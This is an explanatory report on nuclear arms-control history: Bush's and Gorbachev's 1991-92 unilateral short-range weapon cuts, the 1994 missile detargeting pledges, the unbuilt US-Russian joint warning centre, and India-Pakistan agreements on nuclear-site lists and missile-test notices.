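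A treaty would have taken too long. START, the treaty on long-range weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July, took almost ten years to negotiate and did not enter into force until December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist. In his televised address, Bush (1991) said that opening negotiations on battlefield weapons "would only perpetuate these systems", since neither side gives up a weapon it is still bargaining over.

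The weapons had also lost most of their military use. NATO had planned to fire its nuclear shells and short-range missiles from Germany at an invading Soviet army, and they would have landed in Germany or its neighbours. By 1991 Germany had reunified and the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe had dissolved. Senior American officers had been discussing cuts for some time, as Koch describes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed every step. As commander-in-chief, Bush could order the withdrawals without a Senate vote.

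### What each side promised

| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Land mines | None left to destroy | Destroy all |
| Warheads for air-defence missiles | None left to destroy | Move to central storage and destroy some |
| Naval weapons, other than long-range submarine missiles | Remove from ships, attack submarines and naval air bases, and destroy many | Remove from the same places and destroy some |
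| Bombs for shorter-range aircraft | Keep | Put in central storage if the United States did the same |
| Long-range bombers | End their alert | End their alert |
| Long-range missiles | Take those due for removal under START off alert | Take 503 off alert |

For the United States, this meant destroying about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance missile. The navy would bring ashore about 500 weapons that its ships, submarines and aircraft normally carried. The missiles coming off alert were 450 Minuteman IIs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

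The Soviet figures are much less certain because Moscow never said how many short-range weapons it had. Later estimates for 1991 range from about 15,000 to nearly 22,000. CIA analysts calculated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) that Gorbachev's measures would destroy almost 75 percent of the stock. They doubted he could carry them out and expected him to ask for American help.

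The January round was mostly about long-range forces. In his State of the Union address on 28 January, Bush announced that the United States would stop production of the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft and cancel a small long-range missile. The next day, Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's promises on Russia's behalf and made the vague ones specific. Russia would destroy a third of its naval short-range weapons, half of its nuclear air-defence warheads and half of its bombs for shorter-range aircraft.

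### How Bush's speech invited a reply

Bush attached a request to nearly every step he announced. Some requests mirrored the American step, as when he asked Moscow to take naval weapons off its ships. He went further in asking the Soviet Union to destroy its nuclear land mines and air-defence warheads. The United States no longer had either type, so Moscow would be giving them up without a matching American cut.

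Bush also proposed exchanging limits on different kinds of weapons. The United States would take its bombers off alert, and as "a comparable gesture" the Soviet Union would keep its mobile missiles in their garrisons. Both forces could be readied and moved at short notice, and each alarmed the other side more than it alarmed its owner. Treaty negotiators might have argued for months over whether the two steps were equivalent, but Bush could simply propose the exchange.

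Bush set no deadline and did not threaten to bring the weapons back if Moscow refused. Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that the American cuts would go ahead whatever the reply. But he warned that without a Soviet response "an historic opportunity will have been lost". He telephoned Gorbachev and Yeltsin before going on air, and told viewers that both sounded positive, although Gorbachev had not had time to absorb the details.

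Gorbachev phoned back eight days later with his answer. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes the transcripts of both calls, which the National Security Archive has published. Gorbachev accepted most of Bush's requests and added his own. He offered to destroy all naval short-range nuclear weapons if the United States would, and to put aircraft bombs into storage on the same condition. He also stopped nuclear tests for a year and invited the United States to do the same.

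Bush did not accept these offers. He wanted to keep American bombs in Europe for the sake of NATO, and the United States halted testing a year later because Congress insisted on it. The unanswered requests did not hold up the other measures, which is an advantage over a treaty, where one disputed clause can delay everything else. The method worked less well for the largest cuts. Bush wanted both sides to scrap all land-based missiles with several warheads, but neither would do that on trust. They wrote it into a second START treaty in January 1993, which never entered into force.

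### What the two sides carried out, and how anyone knew

The American withdrawals took nine months. On 2 July 1992 Bush announced that they were complete in a *Statement on the United States Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (1992). Other governments could confirm parts of this. South Korea's president, Roh Tae-woo, had declared in December 1991 that his country had no nuclear weapons on its soil, and NATO governments knew what had left their bases. Dismantling the weapons took longer, and workers in Texas took apart the last nuclear artillery shell in 2003.

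Soviet and then Russian troops also moved quickly, and by May 1992 they had brought the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics back to Russia. Ukraine had interrupted the rail shipments in March because its president, Leonid Kravchuk, said he could not be sure that Russia would destroy the weapons rather than keep them. The shipments resumed in April after Moscow agreed to let Ukraine monitor the destruction. Ukraine could bargain for this because it still had some of the warheads, whereas the United States had already promised its own cuts unconditionally and had nothing comparable to withhold.

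Destroying so many warheads was much slower. The *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary*, kept by Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, contains a timetable that gave the Soviet Union until 2000 to eliminate its missile warheads and artillery shells. The CIA was right that Moscow would need help. Bush had offered in his speech to discuss storing and dismantling warheads, and the United States paid for safer railway wagons, containers and storage sites under a law he signed in December 1991. American officials saw the equipment, but Russia did not let them watch its workers take warheads apart.

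At a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2000, Russian Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov said that the naval weapons were all in central storage and that Russia had destroyed a third of them. He said it had also destroyed half of the air-defence warheads and half of the aircraft bombs, and had nearly finished destroying the missile warheads, shells and mines. He gave no starting totals, so nobody outside the Russian government could use these fractions to calculate how many weapons Russia had destroyed.

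A pledge about weapons is easier to check against a starting total. When Gorbachev pledged in 1991 to take 503 long-range missiles off alert, the step was smaller than it sounded, because the 503 included some missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated. An American intelligence paper written that month, reproduced in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, pointed this out. Its analysts could tell because the two sides had exchanged lists of long-range missiles in September 1990 as part of the START talks, but the analysts had no such list for artillery shells.

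### The argument over compliance

American officials began to complain in public in 2004, when Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, said there was considerable concern that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. Russia's foreign ministry replied within days that it had carried out practically all of the reductions. It also disputed that it had any obligations, saying the initiatives had been gestures of goodwill. In 2009 a bipartisan commission that Congress had set up concluded that Russia was no longer in compliance.

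Russia's short-range missiles are the hardest part of its record to reconcile with the pledges. Gorbachev promised to eliminate the missiles' nuclear warheads, and Yeltsin said that Russia had stopped making them. Russia has since equipped about 13 brigades with a new missile, the Iskander, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Russia has broken the pledge if it was a permanent ban on such nuclear warheads, but may have kept it if Gorbachev was promising only to destroy the 1991 stock. A treaty would have included a definition to settle this question, and probably a commission to discuss disputes.

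The State Department's findings have been inconsistent. The 2022 edition of its annual compliance report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, although the Iskander had been in service for years. The Heritage Foundation's *Annual Compliance Report* complained that an earlier edition had left out Russian violations altogether. The department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) generally reserves the word "violation" for breaches of legal duties, not political promises. It describes its discussion of the initiatives as voluntary and moves it to an appendix. The main part of the 2025 edition goes straight from New START to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with no chapter on the initiatives in between.

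Both governments have also reversed parts of their withdrawals, without breaking any agreement. Russia has sent Iskander missile launchers to Belarus, whose president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in 2024 that several dozen Russian nuclear weapons were in his country. The US Congress has ordered the navy to develop a new nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines, from which Bush had removed the old one.

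### Russian short-range weapons in 2026

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia now has about 1,794 short-range warheads. They assign about 767 to the navy, 488 to the air force, 307 to air, missile and coastal defence, and 232 to ground-launched missiles. The United States has about 200, all of them bombs.

Kristensen and colleagues have low confidence in their figure. Almost every Russian launcher of this kind can also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers does not show how many nuclear warheads there are. They raised their estimate from 1,477 the year before, mainly because the head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, said in March 2026 that Russia had "up to 2,000". They had seen no sign of a sudden build-up. Elsewhere in the article, they warn that official and private estimates tend to influence each other.

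The long-term fall is clearer than the current number. Kristensen (2011), in *New Article*, put the Russian total at 3,700 to 5,400, far below any estimate for 1991. Russian and American accounts agree that most of the Soviet stock has gone. Some of it would have gone anyway, because old warheads wear out and Russia in the 1990s could not afford to replace them. The initiatives had more effect on how quickly the weapons came off ships and out of the other republics, which is what Bush had most wanted.

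The withdrawals did not lead to a limit on the short-range weapons that remained. Russia rejects American proposals for one and describes the weapons as a counterweight to NATO's stronger conventional forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Arms Control Today reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*.

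### What made the method work

Matching pledges attract attention when treaties are in trouble. Sokov and Potter (2018) reassessed the 1991 to 1992 pledges in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, when New START and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles both looked likely to lapse. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already asked, in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016), why Barack Obama did not follow Bush's example. It noted that opponents of cuts often answer that the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991 and that nothing similar was happening in Obama's time.

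The collapse mattered because it made both presidents fear that someone else would get hold of Soviet weapons, so Bush was also helping himself when he made it easier for Gorbachev to pull them back. Bush no longer wanted the weapons he was giving up, so he could go first and lose little if Moscow did nothing. A unilateral pledge to give up something useful is much riskier. In 1991 the US government also did not mind that Russia would keep more short-range weapons than the United States, though DiNanno's speech suggests that it does now.

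The pledges also covered physical weapons, which are easier to track than software and take longer to redeploy. Sailors know whether their ship carries a nuclear torpedo, and a nuclear shell sent back to a depot in Texas takes days or weeks to return to Germany. Nobody could fully verify most of the Soviet withdrawals, but foreign intelligence services could watch the trains, guards and depots involved. Some analysts propose matching statements on military AI, but these would cover software, which satellites cannot detect and an officer could remove from a command post and reinstall the same afternoon.

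## Pledges not to aim missiles at each other, and the joint warning centre that never opened, 1994 to 2000

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin promised to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. The promise concerned settings inside missile computers, which other countries cannot see. It took effect within five months and cost almost nothing. China exchanged similar pledges with Russia later that year and with the United States in 1998. In June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin signed a more ambitious agreement to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would compare missile warnings side by side. It was due to open in 2001 but never did.

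### The pledges of 1994 and 1998

*Nukes Without Targets*, a Moscow Times article by the Russian Foreign Ministry arms control official Vladimir Kozin, traces the idea of detargeting missiles to discussions in the ministry soon after the attempted coup of August 1991. Clinton and Yeltsin discussed it in Vancouver in April 1993. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994, Public Papers of the Presidents), they announced that they would direct the "detargeting" of the strategic missiles under their commands by 30 May. Like Bush in 1991, they could do this by giving orders to their own forces. Yeltsin and the British prime minister, John Major, signed a similar statement in February.

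Yeltsin returned to the subject in Paris in May 1997, when he unexpectedly said he would remove the "warheads" from missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he meant only that the missiles would no longer be targeted at those countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge*.

Russia and China went further in September 1994, when Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim strategic nuclear weapons at each other or use nuclear weapons first against each other. Their governments wrote both promises into a friendship treaty in July 2001 (excerpted in Frontline, an Indian magazine) and extended the treaty for five years in 2021 (Fink 2021). The treaty made the Chinese-Russian pledges legally binding, while the American ones are political declarations.

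China wanted the same combination from Washington and at first refused to discuss detargeting without a US pledge of no first use. Jiang dropped the condition when Clinton visited Beijing in June 1998. The White House's *Achievements of U.S.-China Summit* (1998) states that the two countries "will not target strategic nuclear weapons under their respective control at each other". Clinton told reporters that American policy on first use had not changed. He also said the pledge would "completely eliminate" the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond, in *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. That claim was too strong, because China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which already made an accidental nuclear launch from its side unlikely, and changing the target settings on American missiles could not rule one out on the American side.

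### What detargeting changes inside a missile

A ballistic missile's computer guides it to a target the crew selects before launch. The computer can store several targets, or several sets of targets if the missile carries more than one warhead. Before 1994, American missiles on alert were normally set to targets in the war plan. Detargeting meant changing that default setting.

The White House (1994) explained that the change differed by missile type. The submarine-launched Trident I and Trident II and the land-based Peacekeeper would contain no targeting information. The Minuteman III had an older computer that needed a constant reference to keep its guidance aligned, so crews could not leave it blank and set it to points in the ocean instead. The United States had only Russia's assurance that the Russian measures were comparable.

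Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997) that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. He said the General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to re-aim all its silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds, and that American missiles could be re-aimed at Russia just as quickly. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives a broader range of seconds to minutes, which is still short compared with the half-hour flight between the two countries.

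Nobody could check the settings from outside. A silo looks the same in satellite images whatever its missile is aimed at. An inspector would have to read the guidance computer, which would reveal some of the owner's most closely guarded secrets, and a crew could change the setting as soon as the inspector left. Kozin thought that tamper-proof electronic tags could report each computer's state by satellite link, but conceded that they would hardly work on submerged submarines. The two governments adopted no such system. In a 1996 letter to Congress, quoted in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* (Weldon, 1997), Clinton's defense secretary, William Perry, wrote that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting". The later human-control pledge also concerns internal arrangements that the other side cannot inspect.

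### Was it only a gesture?

Blair called the steps "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who wanted more spending on missile defence, also objected that Clinton was misleading voters about the threat. By Weldon's count, Clinton had told audiences 130 times that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, or something close to it. In the debate on the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), Weldon proposed that the president certify whether the United States could verify the claim. Ron Dellums, the Democrat who spoke against the amendment, shared Weldon's concern and objected mainly to the drafting. He did not see how anyone could certify how long it would take to retarget a Russian missile.

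The defenders' best argument was that if a technical fault launched a missile, its warheads would fall in the sea instead of on a city. Even Blair accepted this for American missiles, but he said a Russian missile would switch back automatically to its main wartime target, which might be Chicago or London. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian defence journalist, gave a different account in The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*. He believed that Russian missiles received their targets with the launch order and probably had very little to detarget. He still thought the agreement made accidental war less likely, though it did nothing about a deliberate one.

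Blair and Felgenhauer contradict each other about the Russian missiles, and no outsider could resolve the disagreement. So there is better evidence that Russians became safer from a faulty American missile than that Americans became safer from a faulty Russian one. Neither country gained much protection against an unauthorized launch if the crew could choose a target first. A missile bound for the ocean would still show up on the other side's radar, and officers would have only minutes to work out where it was going.

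Kozin also defended the pledge as a political signal that would ease the "constant psychological pressure" of the nuclear standoff. Jiang said in 1998 that it showed China and the United States were "partners, not adversaries", according to CBS News' *Highlights Of U.S.-China Summit*. Such a signal depends on good relations. In August 2023, during the war in Ukraine, some Russians called for Russia to aim its missiles at the United States and Britain again. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied in its *Press release on the decisions adopted by Russia, the UK and the United States* (2023) that the 1994 agreements were political and created no legal obligations. The ministry did not withdraw from them, and noted that five nuclear-armed states had reaffirmed the detargeting statements in January 2022. Foreign governments cannot tell whether Russian crews still follow those statements.

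### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, about eight months after detargeting took effect, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, off Norway's north-west coast, to study the northern lights. The four-stage Black Brant XII flew steeply north and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe.

To a Russian radar crew, the Norwegian rocket's height and distance looked like those of a Trident missile from an American submarine. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the warning officers, for reasons that remain unknown. Russia put its strategic forces on high alert. Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each received a briefcase for communicating during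 a nuclear decision. Blair says this was the first time an alarm had set off such an emergency conference in Russia. The procedure, from detection to a retaliatory launch, had to fit into 15 minutes, with only three or four for the leaders to decide.

How close this came to war is disputed. A former CIA official called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) treats that claim with some doubt. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) bases a minute-by-minute "timeline for a catastrophe" on the incident, but labels it an extrapolation. The alarm did reach the president, but that alone does not show that he was close to ordering a launch.

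The detargeting pledge did not help the radar crew, because they could not check where American missiles were aimed and an attacker would have re-aimed them before firing. Norway's notice would have helped, and so would having an American officer to ask.

### What officers would have shared in Moscow

By the late 1990s Russia could not afford to maintain its warning satellites properly, and American officials worried that gaps in its coverage would lead to another false alarm. In *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches*, Clinton and Yeltsin (1998) agreed on 2 September to exchange launch data continuously and to consider a joint centre. American and Russian officers held a trial run in Colorado Springs from late December 1999 into January 2000, in case the date change made warning computers malfunction.

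Clinton and Putin signed the full agreement in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The Joint Data Exchange Center would have been the first permanent joint operation of American and Russian military personnel, according to the White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000). An American official told reporters that afternoon that 16 Americans and 17 Russians would staff the centre around the clock, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*. Most would be lieutenants and captains, with secure lines to colonels and generals at their own headquarters.

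The two countries would keep separate displays, set up next to each other, with maps of what each side's satellites and radars had detected. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, lists what each side would report about a ballistic missile:

- the time and area of the launch
- the general class of missile
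- its direction of flight
- the area where the payload would land, and when

Reports on rockets carrying satellites would not include the last item. Each side would process its data before sharing it and would not reveal which sensor had produced it. The official expected reports to appear within about a minute. They would describe launches already under way, unlike notices under the 1988 agreement, which describe planned launches.

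If the Norwegian rocket had flown again with the centre running, a Russian officer with a worrying track on his own screen could have seen on the American screen that a rocket launched from Norway was heading north, and asked the American beside him about it. If the American did not know, he could have called his headquarters. The official gave this answer when a reporter asked why the governments needed a shared room and could not just send each other data, saying that officers with doubts could turn to "people they know on a day to day basis" and resolve them within minutes.

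The plan left a gap in the reporting of other countries' launches. Once the centre was fully running, the two sides would report all their own ballistic missile launches, but they would report another country's launch only if it threatened Russia or the United States or might be misread. Each side would judge whether a launch might be misread from what its own sensors had seen. Reporters pointed out that the West had thought the Norwegian rocket obviously harmless, and asked whether anyone would have reported it. The official replied that launches near Russia would generally qualify, but that the decision would be made case by case.

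Geoffrey Forden, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that Russian officers would not trust American data when relations were tense, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own warning system. He was probably right about a real crisis, since an attacker could leave its missiles off the display. But in January 1995 the two governments were on good terms and the alarm concerned a single rocket, so the Russians might well have believed an American explanation.

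### Taxes, liability and missile defence

In September 2000 the two governments planned to start operating the centre in June 2001, according to the White House's *Joint Statement* on strategic stability. They had chosen a former kindergarten in Moscow to house it. The agreement specified that signs would be only in Russian outside the building and in both English and Russian inside. But it left taxes and customs duties to be settled later, and it barred construction until the two sides had agreed who would pay for any damage.

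Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, and the two sides did not agree. A Pentagon official's remarks in a 2001 story, republished by Fox News (2015), suggest that American officials feared setting a precedent for projects elsewhere. The project also slowed while George W. Bush's new administration reviewed its policy towards Russia.

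In 2006 the United States and Russia settled similar disputes over a plutonium disposal project, which raised hopes that the centre could use the same terms. But in April 2007 two Russian officials said the centre's fate was tied to an American plan to put ten missile interceptors in Poland. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*, Moscow did not want to risk revealing technical details of its warning system to a country that was building defences nearby. American officials seemed surprised by the connection.

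Lawyers were still negotiating in June 2008, less than two months before Russia went to war with Georgia. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), records a day of talks in Moscow. The Russian negotiator, Alexander Bavykin, asked what damage the Americans had in mind. His counterpart, John Arbogast, gave the examples of a drunken visitor smashing the computers and an accident in the car park. Bavykin provisionally accepted that the governments would not sue each other, but he would not exempt American contractors. He said his ministry could not justify such immunity to the Russian parliament, and that contractors should buy insurance and answer to Russian law. The wording on taxes still needed the finance ministry's approval.

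The legal dispute stopped the centre while relations were still fairly good. The Polish missile defence plan came later, so it cannot explain the first years of delay, but it gave Moscow a strategic reason to hold back by the time the lawyers were close to a deal. Detargeting met neither obstacle because each president only had to give an order to his own forces. The joint centre was meant to put officers from both countries in the same room, so the two governments had to settle legal protection for foreign staff, insurance for the building and tax on equipment. Having the officers together could also have made the centre more useful than detargeting in a false alarm.

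Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev tried to revive the centre at their Moscow summit in July 2009, and promised again in Washington in June 2010 to work on sharing launch data. The agreement's original ten-year term ended that month. By then Washington was promoting the data exchange as a step towards cooperation on missile defence, according to *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina, 2010). This tied the exchange more closely to the missile defence dispute that had helped to block it.

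In February 2011 the United States and NATO were still offering to share radar and other warning data. Russia's ambassador in Washington, Sergey Kislyak, wanted assurance that missile defences would not weaken Russia's nuclear deterrent. The American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller replied that "NATO will protect NATO" (The Moscow Times, 2011). The centre has still not been built, and current proposals to share warning data would again need both governments to agree on what their officers may see.

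## India and Pakistan: lists of nuclear sites, the Lahore memorandum and missile-test warnings

On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after attacking each other's air bases, India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear sites. Each foreign ministry gave its list to the other country's diplomats at the same time, according to *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026).

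The lists come from a 1988 promise by India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. A memorandum signed in Lahore in 1999 led to agreements on missile tests in 2005 and nuclear accidents in 2007. The promise and the lists have outlasted several conflicts, but it is hard to show that any of these agreements made those conflicts less dangerous.

### The promise not to attack nuclear sites

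In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq. Pakistan feared that India would do the same to its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, perhaps with Israeli help. At a meeting in Vienna in 1983, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by striking nuclear facilities in Mumbai, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024). India worried that Pakistan's new American F-16s could reach Indian nuclear plants.

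In December 1985, Indian prime minister Rajiv Gandhi and Pakistani president Zia ul-Haq publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Turning the promise into a written agreement took three more years. The Reagan administration encouraged the talks, hoping that the two countries would go on to limit their weapons programmes. Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working, but dropped it because India suspected that Pakistan would use the contacts to bring in mutual inspections.

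Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's new prime minister, concluded the agreement at a summit in Islamabad on 31 December 1988. The text in NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) ends with the names of their foreign secretaries, K. P. S. Menon and Humayun Khan, although many accounts say the two leaders signed it. Under its three short articles, neither country may take part in any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations. These include reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other place that holds nuclear fuel or materials "in any form". Every 1 January, each side must give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites. The agreement took effect in January 1991, and the two countries exchanged their first lists a year later.

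### What the lists leave out

Only the 1999 lists are public. They gave positions only in degrees and minutes, and for some sensitive sites gave the position of a nearby town. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere within a circle three to six kilometres in radius. This imprecision weakens the criticism that the agreement's lists would help an attacker choose targets. Mehmood also presumes that both countries' armed forces enter the listed positions in their planning systems as places not to strike, but concedes that outsiders cannot verify this because war plans are secret.

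The lists are probably incomplete. In January 1992 unnamed Pakistani officials complained that India had left out important sites. Mehmood argues that leaving out sites would not breach the agreement, because each government may choose which ones to protect. That is a generous reading, since the text refers to each party's "nuclear installations and facilities" without exceptions. Neither government has formally accused the other, perhaps because both want to be free to omit sites.

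In 1994 and 1998, India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic centres. Pakistan asked India to pull back troops, missiles and long-range aircraft first. Pakistan relies on the threat of nuclear strikes, including on cities, to deter an invasion, because its army is weaker than India's and its main cities lie near the border. The two governments could agree to spare reactors because neither side's strategy depended on bombing them.

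### The eight items agreed at Lahore

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Hours before its first tests, Pakistan summoned India's high commissioner and warned against an attack on its nuclear sites. India replied that it stood by the 1988 agreement, in which the two countries had promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Seven exchanges of lists had not removed the fear of an attack, but Indian officials had a specific promise they could repeat.

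Nine months later Atal Bihari Vajpayee, the Indian prime minister, travelled to Lahore to meet his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. The two leaders issued a declaration, and their foreign secretaries signed an eight-item memorandum on 21 February 1999. The full text is in NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999).

| Item | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold talks on security concepts and nuclear doctrines | Experts discussed both in August 2005, without an agreement |
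| 2 | Give notice of ballistic missile tests | Agreement in October 2005 |
| 3 | Report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could cause fallout or nuclear war | Narrower agreement in February 2007 |
| 4 | Continue each side's own halt to nuclear tests | Both have done so, without a formal agreement |
| 5 | Conclude an agreement on incidents at sea | None, but a link between coast guards in October 2005 |
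| 6 | Review existing measures periodically | No lasting review process |
| 7 | Improve the hotlines | New foreign secretaries' line and a decision to upgrade the military one |
| 8 | Consult on international disarmament talks | No separate agreement |

Items 2 and 3, which became agreements, require little more than sending a message. The Diplomat's *Looking Back at the 1999 India-Pakistan Lahore Declaration* (2022) describes a basic difference that hindered the talks on doctrine. India has published a doctrine of massive retaliation, but Pakistan deliberately leaves unclear what would make it use nuclear weapons, so that Indian planners cannot be sure how far they can go. Pakistan wanted a formal ban on nuclear tests, but India was unwilling because a ban with Pakistan alone would not bind China, India's main nuclear concern.

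The military hotline connects the two armies' directors general of military operations. In August 2005 the governments decided to upgrade it and to open the hotline between their foreign secretaries by September, according to Rediff's *Indo-Pak to notify before missile tests* (2005).

### Notices of missile tests and nuclear accidents

The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window opens. The United States and Russia give each other only 24 hours' notice. The standard form attached to the agreement has spaces for the dates but not for the launch site or impact area. The sender only confirms that the test will follow the agreement's distance rules, which require a missile to take off at least 40 kilometres from the border and come down at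 least 75 kilometres from it. Separate warnings to pilots and ships show which areas to avoid.

The agreement covers only ballistic missiles. Pakistan tested its first cruise missile on 11 August 2005, five days after negotiators had settled the text. Manpreet Sethi, an Indian specialist, told The Diplomat that cruise missiles are hard to add because Pakistan intends them for nuclear warheads and India mainly for conventional ones. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers launches from submarines, because it applies to "sea launched, surface-to-surface" missiles and does not mention launches from under water. India gave no notice before a submarine missile test in 2016, which caused resentment in Pakistan, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024).

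Under the 2007 *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, India and Pakistan must each immediately report an accident with their own nuclear weapons that could send fallout across the border or start a nuclear war. In the Lahore memorandum, they had also promised to report "unexplained" incidents, which could have included a false alarm on a warning screen. The 2007 agreement does not cover false alarms, although the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow covers some.

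The 2007 agreement needs renewing every five years. In February 2017, Pakistan announced an extension the day after the term ended (Dawn, 2017). That extension ran until February 2022. In May 2022, The Diplomat still described the next renewal as due that year, so the agreement may have lapsed by the time of the accident that March.

### Kargil and the standoff of 2001 to 2002

The Lahore memorandum gave experts until the middle of 1999 to work out the details. By then the two countries were at war. Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the ceasefire line through Kashmir. India fought from May to July to drive them out. Sharif agreed to withdraw after meeting Bill Clinton in Washington on 4 July.

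In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament, and India and Pakistan sent armies to the border, where they stayed for months. The two countries still exchanged their lists of nuclear sites on 1 January 2002. During the standoff Pakistan tested three types of ballistic missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and led to hurried diplomacy in Western capitals.

With the 2005 agreement in place, neither country tested missiles in the aftermath of the 2008 Mumbai attacks or the 2019 air clashes. The Stimson Center does not credit the agreement alone for this restraint. The restraint did not hold in 2025, when Pakistan test-fired its Abdali ballistic missile on 3 May, four days before Indian strikes began.

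### The missile that landed in Pakistan

Pakistani radar picked up a supersonic object over northern India at 6.43 pm Pakistani time on 9 March 2022. The object crossed the border three minutes later and crashed less than four minutes after that near the town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) identifies it as very likely a BrahMos, an Indian cruise missile. It carried no warhead and injured nobody. A Soviet missile had landed in China in a similar accident in 1986.

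Pakistani officials said that India did not use its military hotlines, and the Indian foreign secretary did not call his counterpart either. Pakistan's armed forces announced the incident on 10 March, and Pakistan protested to India the same day. India admitted the accidental launch on 11 March, about 48 hours after it happened. On 12 March, in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Press Information Department demanded a joint investigation and asked why India had waited. India held its own inquiry and dismissed three officers in August.

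In the meantime Pakistan had to guess what India intended. According to Indian press reports cited by the Federation of American Scientists, Pakistan's air-defence centre stopped all flights for nearly six hours and put forward bases on high alert until 14 March. Other reports, repeated by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), say that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. An Indian government lawyer later told a court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

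Other governments played little part in easing tensions. The US State Department said it had no sign that the launch was anything but an accident. China's foreign ministry urged the two countries to talk, investigate and set up a way to notify each other.

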